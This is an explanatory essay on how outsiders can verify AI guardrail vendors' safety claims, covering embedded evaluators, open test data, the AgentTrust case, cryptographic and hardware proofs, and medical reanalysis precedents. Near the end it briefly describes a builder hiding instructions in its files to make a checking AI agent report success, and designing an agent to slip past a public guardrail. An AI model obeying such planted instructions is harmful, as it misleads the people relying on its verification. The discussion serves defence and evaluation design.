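In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR, an independent evaluator, has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

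Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the start of the arrangement in October. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Under its criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

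*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that the largest developers mostly decide what outsiders test, who does it, who pays and what the public sees. Some developers have limited what evaluators could learn about a model or demanded results very quickly. An evaluator with a few days can run a standard benchmark, but has little time to investigate a strange result or design a test the developer hasn't thought of. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators in companies will make review on the company's terms seem normal.

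That risk is real, but an evaluator who had stayed outside Anthropic would not have seen the private version of the August report. If a law guaranteed access, evaluators would not have to choose between seeing the evidence and being free to criticise. Illinois passed such a law in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks, starting in 2028.

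### What a two-person firm can get

Illinois's law doesn't apply to a small guardrail vendor, and most other plans are for large developers too. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require licensed verification organisations to assess large developers every six months. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five such organisations. A law California passed in September lets the state recognise these organisations but doesn't require anyone to hire one.

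Kalkar and colleagues would extend verification to the ordinary AI products that businesses build and use, and expect some verifiers to be as small as a single consultant. One consultant might suit a small vendor. But they say a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the verifier examined. A vendor that updates its guardrail every few weeks would need a new review each time, or a verifier that can rerun most of the tests automatically. Kalkar and colleagues don't think every product needs outside verification, since the same model might screen job applicants at one company and draft emails at another. Likewise, a guardrail that protects payments at a bank deserves more scrutiny than the same guardrail on a recipe website.

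In reviews of large developers, Barrett's team needed four person-months and METR's assessment took about six. If a person-month costs $12,000, that is $48,000 and about $75,000. Four person-months is all the labour a two-person firm has in two months. Testing a guardrail should take far less work than assessing a frontier model, and a builder could pay for only the part that an outsider does best. Relabelling 1,000 test prompts at one a minute takes about 17 hours. In a day, an outsider can read the claim and list everything it leaves undefined, which is how Barrett's team found many of its concerns.

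GuardBench, the European Commission benchmark that IBM's guardrails topped, is free to use, and the builder doesn't choose the test cases. But the builder still controls the rest of the evaluation. It can run the benchmark repeatedly in private and announce only the good scores, and its training data may include GuardBench's public datasets.

Academic researchers sometimes test guardrails for free, but a vendor can't order such a test or choose when it happens. Liu's results for Sentinel appeared about a year after Qualifire published its own, and a vendor could have changed its product many times in that period. Vendors also make little use of these free tests, as the Edinburgh team found when it asked for access.

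Peer review is slower than most product cycles, since a conference or journal usually takes months to decide. Referees normally read the paper without running the tool. They might have questioned Ivry and Nahum's F1 score, but they would probably not have discovered how Sentinel performs on attacks against agents. Still, a vendor that has written up its method can get useful criticism from peer review for little money.

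A builder can also offer a cash prize to anyone who gets an attack past its guardrail. An unclaimed prize is stronger evidence if more capable people tried to win it. Suppose each skilled attacker has a 10% chance of success. If ten try independently, there is a 35% chance that all will fail, but with fifty the chance is only 0.5%. A builder that announces "nobody won" without saying how many people took part has disclosed very little. The prize must also be large enough to attract people who could earn money elsewhere, and someone other than the builder should decide whether an attack succeeded. Prizes reward only missed attacks, so a builder whose guardrail blocked every prompt, including harmless ones, would never pay out. The builder can fix this by publishing the guardrail's false positive rate for the same version and threshold.

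Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, an outside body can certify how a company manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how the company reviews them. The certificate doesn't show what share of attacks a guardrail catches, and a company could follow its procedures carefully while selling a weak product. A customer who sees the certificate beside a claim of 98% accuracy may wrongly assume that the certifier checked both.

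Finally, a small vendor or its customer can hire a company that sells security testing of AI systems, such as the British firm Mindgard. Such firms are third parties in ISO/IEC's sense, but they also have something to gain, because every report of a failed guardrail helps sell more testing. Vendors can choose attacks that make a product look strong, and these firms can do the opposite. Nonprofits and researchers can also have something to gain. Several of the 48 people who signed the frontier auditing proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, and two of the organisations behind the paper on verification are the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence.

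This doesn't make their findings wrong, and someone paid to find failures will often look harder than a builder would. A customer who has both a vendor's figure and a testing firm's figure can reasonably guess that the truth lies between them only if both used the same version, threshold and kind of attack. If the vendor reports 95% recall on direct requests for harmful content and the testing firm reports 20% on instructions hidden in documents, both figures may be right, and their average would not measure recall on either kind of attack.

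## What open data lets an outsider check

A vendor that can't afford an outside test can still publish the data behind its own test so that anyone can check its safety claim. How much outsiders can check depends on what the vendor publishes.

### Levels of openness

Many product pages give only a summary score, such as "95% accurate on 300 cases". A reader who has several such scores can check whether they are consistent, which is enough to notice the odd F1 score in the Sentinel paper but not to explain it.

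If the vendor publishes the test cases and their labels, an outsider can judge whether the cases resemble the product's intended use, dispute individual labels and run other tools on the same cases. If the vendor also publishes the training data, an outsider can check whether it overlaps with the test cases, as Liu did with PIGuard.

The next level is the raw output for every case. Suppose a new version of a guardrail gets 291 of 300 cases right, up from 285. It may have fixed six mistakes and made no new ones, or fixed 11 and made five new ones. The summary score is the same either way, but a customer whose traffic resembles those five cases should not upgrade.

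Code lets an outsider rerun the test and change one setting at a time, but only if the vendor also records the settings. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can score a model by the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers or by the text it writes, and that the two methods can give different scores. The paper recommends that evaluators record the method, the settings for generating text and the exact version of each dataset.

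The last two levels cover what happened before the published result. Full run logs list every test, including failed and abandoned ones. A dated version history shows when the builder changed the tool, the test cases and the scoring program.

### A worked case: AgentTrust

An outsider can check a lot about AgentTrust because the independent researcher Chenglin Yang released it in May 2026 with the code and two sets of test cases. Yang used 300 of the cases during development and calls the other 630 independent. AgentTrust intercepts the actions an AI agent tries to take, such as shell commands and database queries, and allows them, allows them with a warning, blocks them or refers them to a person. Its core is a set of 170 rules, with an optional language model as a second judge.

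Some of the 300 cases use stand-in web addresses such as evil.com, and Yang wrote four rules that match such names. AgentTrust got 97.0% of the cases right with those rules and 95.0% without them, a difference of six cases. A real attacker would seldom use such an obvious address, so the six extra correct results are little evidence of how AgentTrust would handle real attacks. Yang keeps the four rules in a separate file that the ordinary product doesn't load, and uses 95.0% as the headline figure. Stand-in addresses are a sensible precaution in published data because they don't lead to live attack sites, but they also make a test easier to game.

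Yang wrote the 630 cases after freezing the rules, but then added rules for attacks that AgentTrust had missed and kept those cases in the test. The 96.7% score therefore reflects fixes Yang made after seeing the mistakes. Yang discloses this but doesn't report the score before those fixes.

The same paper also gives a score of 95.4% on the same 630 cases. In a June follow-up, Yang attributes the difference to two settings. The run with the lower score left out the four rules for stand-in addresses and cleared AgentTrust's memory of earlier actions before each case. The scores for the five batches add up to 609 correct answers, and 95.4% of 630 is 601, so the two runs differ by eight. Yang doesn't say how many of the eight come from each setting, but anyone with the code could find out by changing one setting at a time.

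Yang's breakdown of the 96.7% score also doesn't add up to that figure. Yang reports that AgentTrust correctly judged about 99% of the 188 safe actions, about 96% of the 98 moderately risky ones and about 93% of the 344 dangerous ones. That makes about 600 correct answers out of 630, or 95%, so the breakdown probably comes from the lower-scoring run.

An outsider may be able to recover the missing first score. Yang froze the rules at version 0.4.0, and the reproduction instructions include commands for running that version. The outsider would have to copy the 630 cases from the newer release. The run would take a second or two, since AgentTrust takes about 2 milliseconds per case.

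It is less clear whether the released version 0.4.0 contains the frozen rules. Yang counts 170 rules in that version and 170 in version 0.5.0, which produced the published scores, although rules added in between should have raised the total. Yang may have widened existing rules, or the released version 0.4.0 may already include the repairs, in which case running it would only reproduce a score close to the published one. The dated history of the rules file should show which happened, if Yang saved the repairs as separate changes.

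The June follow-up also tests the rules on 189 new cases, of which they classified only 48.1% correctly. They flagged 22.4% of the harmless actions and missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones. The new cases are harder, so this result can't replace the missing first score either. About half depend on intent. For example, the same command could be routine debugging or password theft, and no rule that uses only the command can distinguish the two. Still, 48.1% is the only published score for these rules on cases that weren't used to develop them. Yang describes the 630 older cases as "held back from tuning", but later repeats that the rules include repairs prompted by those cases. A reader who stopped at the first description would mistake 95.4% for a score on unseen cases.

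Open code also lets outsiders check how a builder treated its competitors. Yang planned to include Meta's Llama Guard 3 in the comparison, but couldn't reach its hosting service from mainland China without a proxy. The testing program still has the option to include it, so someone elsewhere can run the comparison.

Another competitor, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, flagged 96.2% of the harmless actions among the 300 cases. It relied on the language model DeepSeek-V3, which flagged only 7.5% of the same actions when Yang's program asked it directly. Yang blames NeMo's chatbot-oriented design, but Yang also wrote the prompt that NeMo used. Anyone can rewrite that prompt and see whether the result holds.

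Yang did not publish the output for each case, so AgentTrust meets all but one of the requirements for an open release as defined here. This hardly matters for the rules, because they give the same answer every time and anyone can regenerate the results. It matters more for the language models that Yang tested as judges, because their answers can change between runs.

The rules got 284 of the 300 development cases right in June, one fewer than in May. Yang attributes such differences to the four extra rules and the clearing of memory, but neither explains this one, because the May figure of 95.0% already excluded those rules and that test had also cleared the memory. One case makes no practical difference, but a file of outputs from each run would show which case had changed and in which direction.

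Yang volunteered nearly all the facts behind these criticisms. A vendor that published only the 96.7% figure would have looked better and given its critics nothing to examine.

### Which distortions open data can reveal

The table lists six ways in which a builder's result can mislead, and what an outsider would need to detect each of them.

| Distortion | Can open data reveal it? | What the outsider needs |
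|---|---|---|
| Favourable test | Mostly | Test cases and labels, knowledge of how customers use the product, and other cases to run it on |
| Flexible scoring | Mostly | Raw outputs and scoring code, to try other reasonable rules, and a dated plan to show which rule came first |
| Adjustment to the test | Partly | Dated versions of both the tool and the test, or new cases |
| Unreported runs | Rarely | A complete list of runs kept by someone other than the builder |
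| Invented data | Often, if outsiders can run the tool | The exact version and settings, and original records if the builder says the cases came from real use |
| Overstated wording | Usually | The claim, the test cases and a full description of the method |

Outsiders can catch invented outputs fairly easily if they can run the tool and it always gives the same answer to the same input. If a builder has faked 5% of the outputs, rerunning just 60 cases chosen at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of hitting at least one fake. The check is weaker when answers vary from run to run, because a mismatch may be innocent. It also can't detect invented cases, such as "customer messages" that no customer sent.

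A full description of the method can expose overstated wording even without the raw data. Yang's follow-up reports that AgentTrust blocked no harmless action in a run of 45,000 actions, but the run was a simulation that replayed a much smaller set of cases many times. If it used the 189 new cases, as Yang's discussion suggests, it contained only 58 different harmless actions, the number that fits all the published false positive rates. Zero wrong blocks among 58 harmless actions is consistent with a true rate of wrong blocks of up to about 5%. Yang also calls one variant of the rules "max-tuned", although it differs only in having the four rules for stand-in addresses.

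Unreported runs are the hardest to detect. A folder with one successful run looks the same whether the builder ran the test once or deleted nine failures. Yang disclosed the later repairs, so the release shows that they raised the score, but it can't show how many times Yang ran the 630 cases.

### What openness costs

Publishing a test makes it less useful. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, explain that developers collect training data from the web, so later models may absorb the test cases and score higher without being more capable. Researchers can sometimes detect this afterwards, but they can't undo it, and the risk grows as a test ages. Raza and colleagues would discard a model's result on any benchmark with a contamination score of 0.40 or more and treat the ability as unmeasured. They would still count a result at 0.35, so a partly contaminated test can stay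 in use.

Public prompt collections often reuse one another's prompts, so even a careful builder who trains a guardrail on one collection and tests it on another may unknowingly train on some of the test cases. Publishing the training data would let others check for this overlap, but vendors often regard that data as their main asset.

Some data is too dangerous to publish. A test of whether a guardrail stops requests for help with biological weapons may contain details that would help someone make them, and a list of attacks that work could help people attack every product that failed the test. Yang published seven attack sequences that AgentTrust looks for, on the grounds that MITRE and others had already documented them, but a vendor whose researchers had found new attacks could not make that argument.

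Privacy is also an obstacle to publishing test data, because the most realistic harmless prompts are messages from actual customers, which may contain names, passwords or medical details. A vendor can replace these with invented messages, but then outsiders can't judge how closely the test resembles real traffic. Or it can show the originals to a few people under a confidentiality agreement, but then everyone else has to take their word for what the data shows.

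The builder also keeps the logs and can remove runs before publishing the logs. Version histories are only slightly better evidence. Git, the system most programmers use, takes its dates from the author's computer and lets the author rewrite the history before releasing it.

Copies held by others are harder for a builder to alter. Yang distributes AgentTrust through PyPI, a public index of Python software. PyPI records the upload date and doesn't let developers replace a file with a different one under the same name. A copy of version 0.4.0 there would therefore be better evidence of the frozen rules than the same version in Yang's own repository. But no outside service records what a builder runs privately and never uploads.

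### Private tests held by someone else

An outside organisation can prevent leakage by keeping its test cases secret. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený of the language company RWS created M-GATE, a benchmark that measures how well AI models command 30 languages. They have tested more than 50 models and post the scores on a public leaderboard, but they release only a few examples, none of which are part of the live test. A guardrail vendor could submit its product to a similar test of attacks and harmless prompts.

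When a test is secret, readers have to trust the tester instead of the vendor, because they can't check whether the labels are right or whether the cases favour one product. For M-GATE's grammar questions, Burkert and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that leading models found hard. That is a reasonable way to build a demanding test, but the choice of models can skew the results. If a tester throws out every question that model A answers correctly, A will do badly beside a model B that makes different mistakes, even if B is no better overall. Because M-GATE's questions are secret, readers can't check whether this happened.

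The tester can reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of the test file before testing begins. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The tester can release the cases a year later, once it has replaced them with new ones. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the tester used these cases, and examine the labels.

A builder can publish half of its test cases and keep the other half secret. If a guardrail scores 95% on 500 public cases and 85% on 500 similar secret ones, the builder has probably tuned it to the public half, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. With 50 cases in each half, a gap of 10 points could still be chance.

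Test prompts are also hard to keep secret when a guardrail runs only on the vendor's servers. The tester has to send every prompt to the vendor, which could store the prompts and train on them before the next round of testing. A tester can avoid this if it can download the guardrail and run it on its own computers.

### Proof that a stated model produced the outputs

Outsiders can use cryptography to check results from a model that the developer won't release. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers attach a mathematical proof to their benchmark results. The proof shows that a model with fixed weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) achieved the stated score on public test cases, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. This would prevent a developer from inventing outputs or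 secretly using a larger model for the test.

Such proofs have been very slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a 7-billion-parameter model. For another system and a 13-billion-parameter model, it cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days of preparation. Many guardrails are an easier case because they return a single label instead of a long answer.

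Newer systems are much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports proving a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, a test of 1,000 prompts of that length would take about 26 hours and cost $64, which a two-person firm could afford. The proofs would fill about 140 gigabytes, and checking them would take about five hours on one processor core.

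But Sable proves the computations of a modified model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, the modified model's first choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof would therefore apply to a vendor's product only if the vendor sold the modified version. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose the weights of a closed model. Solberg therefore intends the system for models whose weights are already public. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so an outsider with a suitable GPU could simply rerun a test of such a model.

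FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, does hide the weights, and its proofs are about 18.8 megabytes each. It handles 1,024 tokens at a time and by default proves only one token of output. That would suit a guardrail that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", but not one that must process a long contract all at once.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reveals only the values along a path through the model, so it is closer to a spot check than to a full proof. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model, while the new method needs a few milliseconds. Its proofs are larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and include the weights along the path, which a vendor may want to keep private.

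Hardware can provide similar evidence with less computation. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner can't see into or alter. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which program ran there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test a private model on private cases. The developer loads the model in encrypted form, the auditor loads the test, and neither sees the other's material. The signed result identifies the model, the test and the score. This would prevent a vendor from keeping the tester's prompts.

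Their prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens, enough for 500 short prompts, cost $5.80 and would take about 15 hours. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of using a GPU, but the detailed results ($5.80 against $0.12) imply about 48 times. The lower figure compares an ordinary processor, without the sealed area, to a GPU. Readers can find this error because the paper includes the detailed results. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with the same protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

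Everyone has to trust the company behind the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have also found ways to attack such sealed areas, and a successful attack could expose both the model and the test.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that checks a guardrail in daily use instead of during a test. An AI agent and a publicly available guardrail run inside the sealed area, and with each answer a user can get a signed statement that the guardrail was in place. In simulated attacks, the check detected every altered guardrail, answer and statement. The method slowed the system by about a third. Renting the computer cost $0.19 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic machine without the sealed area.

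Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the signature as proof of safety. In one of their experiments, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the signature would still have been valid each time it missed something. The guardrail must also be public for the signature to mean anything, so a dishonest developer can study it and build an agent that gets past it.

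These proofs don't show that a test was fair or that its labels were correct, and a vendor could still obtain ten valid proofs and publish only the best. The design by Schnabl and colleagues publishes each signed result in a public register, which would help if vendors could not run the same test elsewhere. The register would also need to record each test when it starts, so that a vendor could not hide a bad run by stopping it before it produced a result.

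## Whether anyone checks open data

Publishing data lets outsiders check a claim, but someone competent still has to check it. AgentTrust's published breakdown doesn't add up to its headline score, but most customers will never do the addition. In medicine and social science, where many journals encourage or require open data, researchers have measured how often data is actually provided, how often the results hold up and how often anyone looks at the data.

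### Promised data that never arrives

Many papers promise their data "on request". Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested that promise by requesting data for 1,792 articles from 333 open-access journals, all of whose authors had said they would share it. They got no reply for 1,538 articles, a reply without data for 132, and the data for 122 (6.8%). Some who ignored the survey might have helped a colleague with a specific research question, but a reader who wants to check a result is also a stranger and may be ignored too.

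Trials in leading journals show a similar gap between the data promised and the data available. In *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021) examined 487 trials in *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Investigators on 334 trials declared that they would share data, but only two sets of patient data were publicly available on a journal's website. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* reports that requests for data from 130 surgical trials succeeded for four. Two of the four dated from before medical editors began requiring a data sharing statement and two from after. The teams behind five of the 130 trials had invited requests by email, but none answered.

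*Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) combined 105 studies of data and code sharing, covering more than 2.1 million medical articles. Between 2016 and 2021, about 8% of articles included a statement that their data was public, but the data was actually available for only about 2%. Fewer than 0.5% had public code. Declarations of sharing became more common over the years without an increase in actual sharing.

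Hamilton and colleagues needed the data behind 110 studies of data sharing. The data for 70 were already public, and researchers shared the data for another 20 when asked. Lists of journal articles are easier to share than trial records because they contain no private patient information, but people who care about openness also seem much more likely to practise it. A customer can find out whether a vendor does so by emailing to ask for its data. Until the files arrive, "data available on request" deserves no more trust than a score published without any data.

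### What happens when someone reruns the analysis

*The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* make data sharing a condition of publishing a trial. For *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (2018), Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues requested data from 37 trials covered by these policies and got usable data for 17 (46%), below the 80% they had set as the mark of an effective policy. One research team asked for £607 to prepare the data from its two trials.

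Naudet and colleagues reproduced all the main results of 14 of the 17 trials. In two others they found an error in the code or small numerical differences, but reached the same conclusions. They could not repeat the analysis of the last trial because its paper described the method too vaguely.

These results are reassuring, but researchers who are confident in their findings may share data more readily, so the 20 missing trials could be worse. Naudet and colleagues also worked mostly from data that the original teams had already cleaned and coded, so their check would have missed any distortion from that stage. Similarly, a vendor's spreadsheet that marks each guardrail decision "correct" or "incorrect" will always reproduce the vendor's accuracy figure. An outsider needs the prompts and raw outputs to check the marks.

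*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger check, using a sample of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. Data were available for 144 of them (24%), and the team rebuilt the data for another 38 from the original sources. The team tested 143 of these papers and reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effect or 0.05 of the original p-value. If the untested datasets would have done equally well, an outsider could confirm only about 22% of the 600 papers even approximately.

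Code made a large difference. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, the team approximately reproduced 91% of the papers that came with the original data and code, and precisely reproduced 77%. The effort needed many people. Miske's paper has 128 authors, and the wider programme, which also repeated experiments with new data, involved 865 researchers, according to Karolinska Institutet (2026).

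Help from the original authors matters too. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open practices, describes a check of 35 articles with reusable data from a journal with a sharing policy. The checkers reproduced 11 without help and another 11 with the authors' help. In the remaining 13, they could not reproduce at least one number, although 95% of all the numbers matched to within 10%. If a two-person vendor closes or moves on to another product, there may be nobody left to help.

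### Code that no longer runs

Even published code often fails on someone else's computer. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2021) ran more than 9,000 files written in R, a statistical programming language, from 2,109 packages of data and code in Harvard's public repository. On the first attempt, 74% crashed. After a program fixed common faults, such as folder names that existed only on the author's computer, 56% still crashed.

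These percentages leave out files that hit the time limit of one hour per file or five hours per package. With those included, only 952 of 7,659 files (12%) ran to the end unaltered. Some of the rest might have finished with more time, and some probably failed because the program had no information about the order in which to run them. Whether a file ran therefore doesn't show whether the published result is right, and Trisovic and colleagues compared the output with the reported results for only three packages.

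Missing or incompatible software libraries caused many of the crashes. A guardrail that depends on a particular version of a language model and a dozen libraries could fail the same way within a year. A builder can prevent much of this by recording every version and testing the release on a clean computer before publishing it. Outside pressure seems to help too. Code ran most often in packages from the journals with the strictest policies. One of those journals checks before publication that the code produces the paper's results.

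### Few reanalyses, and fewer by outsiders

Researchers who reanalyze a trial's data may question the original analysis as well as repeat it. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014), a study led by Shanil Ebrahim at Stanford, searched more than three decades of medical literature and found only 37 published reanalyses that addressed the original trial's question. Five of these were by entirely independent authors.

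Thirteen of the 37 reanalyses (35%) reached a different conclusion from the original paper about whom to treat. Nine favoured treating more patients, one favoured treating fewer, and three favoured treating different patients. At least eight of the 13 must have come from teams that included an original author, so most of them were not cases of outsiders catching a builder's mistakes.

In Conger (2014), *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers*, the study's senior author, John Ioannidis, warns that the 35% may be partly an artefact, because a reanalysis that merely confirms a trial is hard to publish. Naudet's team avoided this problem by choosing its trials before seeing the data, and it overturned no conclusions. Conger also describes a trial which found that a treatment for bleeding veins in the gullet reduced deaths but did not prevent further bleeding.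 A reanalysis of the same patients with a different statistical model found the reverse.

### Study 329

The reanalysis of Study 329 overturned a published safety claim. In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested its antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents with depression, alongside the older drug imipramine and a placebo. A 2001 journal article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". The following year, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, according to figures from New York's attorney general cited in Doshi (2015), *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*.

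*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to the company's original plan. On a depression scale from 0 to 52, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. This 1.6-point gap was smaller than the 4 points the plan had defined as a meaningful difference. The differences between the trial's three groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.20).

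The 2001 article reported success only on four measures that were not in the plan. The company said it had added them before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for proof but never received it.

The article had also understated the harms. The table shows how many patients had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves, according to each account.

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
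|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The company had mostly recorded these events as "emotional lability", a label that could also cover ordinary mood swings. Le Noury and colleagues went back to the doctors' descriptions and classified them without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug, which accounts for some of the increase.

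The company's report, which was already on GSK's website, was enough to show that paroxetine had not worked. But the team needed the original forms on each patient, about 77,000 pages, to check the harms properly. GSK provided them only through a remote connection that showed one page at a time and didn't allow printing. Reading the forms of 93 of the 275 patients took about a thousand hours, so reading all of them would have taken about 3,000. At least 1,000 pages were missing. The project lasted two years, generated more than 250,000 words of email and had no grant.

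One of the reanalysts was an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents from the clinical trial, so the team doesn't meet the definition of independent review used here. But they sent GSK their analysis plan in advance and published their data and code. Their figures for depression scores matched the company's, so readers don't have to trust the team on that point. The figures for harms depend more on judgment, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that classifying a few patients differently would change the totals.

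Critics who reanalyse data have as much freedom over how to score it as the original authors had. *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, written by the trial's own investigators, rejects a reanalysis that found no benefit. The investigators object that their critics used superseded scoring rules, had no clear plan in advance and left out one of the four treatment groups. Readers can't simply take the investigators' word either, because they have a reputation to defend. But readers can examine each disputed choice because the data is available to both sides.

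A correct check may also have little effect. In 2002 an official at the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed Study 329 and called it a failed trial. GSK maintained that the journal article on the trial reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors, and by September 2015 the journal had neither corrected nor retracted it.

### Why so few people check

A check helps everyone who might use a product, but whoever does it bears the whole cost. Suppose that checking a guardrail's release costs $3,000 and saves each customer an average of $100 by preventing a bad purchase. With 200 customers, the check is worth $20,000 in total, but no customer would spend $3,000 to save $100. With 20 customers, it is worth only $2,000, so it would not be worth doing even if they shared the bill.

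Small tools have fewer people who might check their data. If each reader of a release has a 1% chance of examining it closely, a release with 20 readers has an 18% chance of getting at least one close check, while a release with 1,000 readers is almost certain to get one. The real chance for popular releases is lower, because readers tend to assume that someone else has already looked.

Academic careers also offer little reward for checking open data. Confirmations are hard to publish, and few journals are interested in a mistake in an unknown company's detector. The original researchers may resent the attention, and one whom Naudet and colleagues contacted raised the risk of "naming and shaming". Liu avoided part of this problem by testing fifteen detectors at once, which made the comparison worth reading even for people who had never heard of most of them. But such a comparison involves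 new tests of each product and seldom a check of every builder's own data.

Those who benefit could pay some of the cost of checking. An online marketplace for AI models could charge a small fee for each listing that makes a safety claim, then pay someone to check a random 5% of them. As with the repeat measurements in Gujarat, builders would not know in advance which releases would be picked. Builders may show a little restraint even in releases that go unchecked, since anyone could examine them later, but this effect weakens once they learn that nobody does.

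### AI agents as checkers

AI agents can now do much of the routine work of reproducing results. CORE-Bench, a benchmark published by Princeton researchers in 2024, tests whether agents can reproduce results from 90 papers using the papers' own code and data. At first the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 the team declared the benchmark solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with automatic marking and 95% after the team corrected marking errors by hand. The team had chosen papers whose code was known to run, so an agent may do less well on an average folder from Harvard's repository. But current agents can often fix missing libraries and wrong folder names, which caused many of the crashes there.

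Rerunning an analysis is easier than finding its errors. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to teams that checked social science papers without AI, with AI assistance, or with AI leading the work. Teams without AI reproduced results about as often as AI-assisted teams, but found more major errors than either other group. The models used were much weaker than today's, so the gap may since have narrowed or closed.

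Cost is the strongest argument for using agents. If each page of the Study 329 forms contained 500 tokens and a model cost $3 per million tokens, reading all 77,000 pages once would cost about $116. At $75 an hour, the thousand hours the reanalysts spent on a third of the forms would cost $75,000. An agent would still have needed GSK's permission to read the files in bulk, and people would have had to review its doubtful classifications.

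False alarms also take time to sort out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 releases are seriously misleading, and an agent catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will flag 80 misleading releases and 90 sound ones, and publishing the list unchecked would damage more honest builders than dishonest ones. If a person needs four hours to review each flagged release, the work takes 680 hours, still far less than the 40,000 hours needed to check all 1,000 by hand at 40 hours each.

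A builder can also prepare for an automated check by running the same agent before publication and fixing only what the agent flags. It could hide instructions in its files telling the agent to report success, the kind of attack that many guardrails are meant to stop. If the agent uses the same model that wrote the builder's scoring program, it may overlook the same mistakes. Using several models and adding deliberate errors to some releases would show how much the agents miss.

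Agents, like human readers, can't find test runs that the builder left out or recognise invented customer messages. Easier checking therefore helps most with exposing errors in arithmetic, scoring and code, and much less with exposing selective publication. It may even lead a dishonest builder to publish selectively rather than alter the results.

### How readers react to disclosure and openness

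Most readers won't check a claim themselves, so their reaction to what the builder discloses matters a good deal. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American physicians to read summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs. They varied the rigour of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company, a public agency or no funder. The physicians gave more credit to rigorous trials but trusted company-funded ones less at every level of rigour. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after a publicly funded one.

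Readers have reason to trust even rigorous company trials less, because the bias that Cochrane found in sponsored studies doesn't show up on the usual checklist of good methods. But if they distrust all company trials equally, a builder with a conflict of interest gains no trust by being more honest than its competitors. It can earn that trust only by offering evidence that a biased builder would find hard to produce.

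Disclosure can also change how the person disclosing behaves. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had participants estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Advisers who were paid when the participant's estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if their interest stayed secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. Participants discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, and their estimates averaged about $18 with disclosure, compared with about $17 without it.

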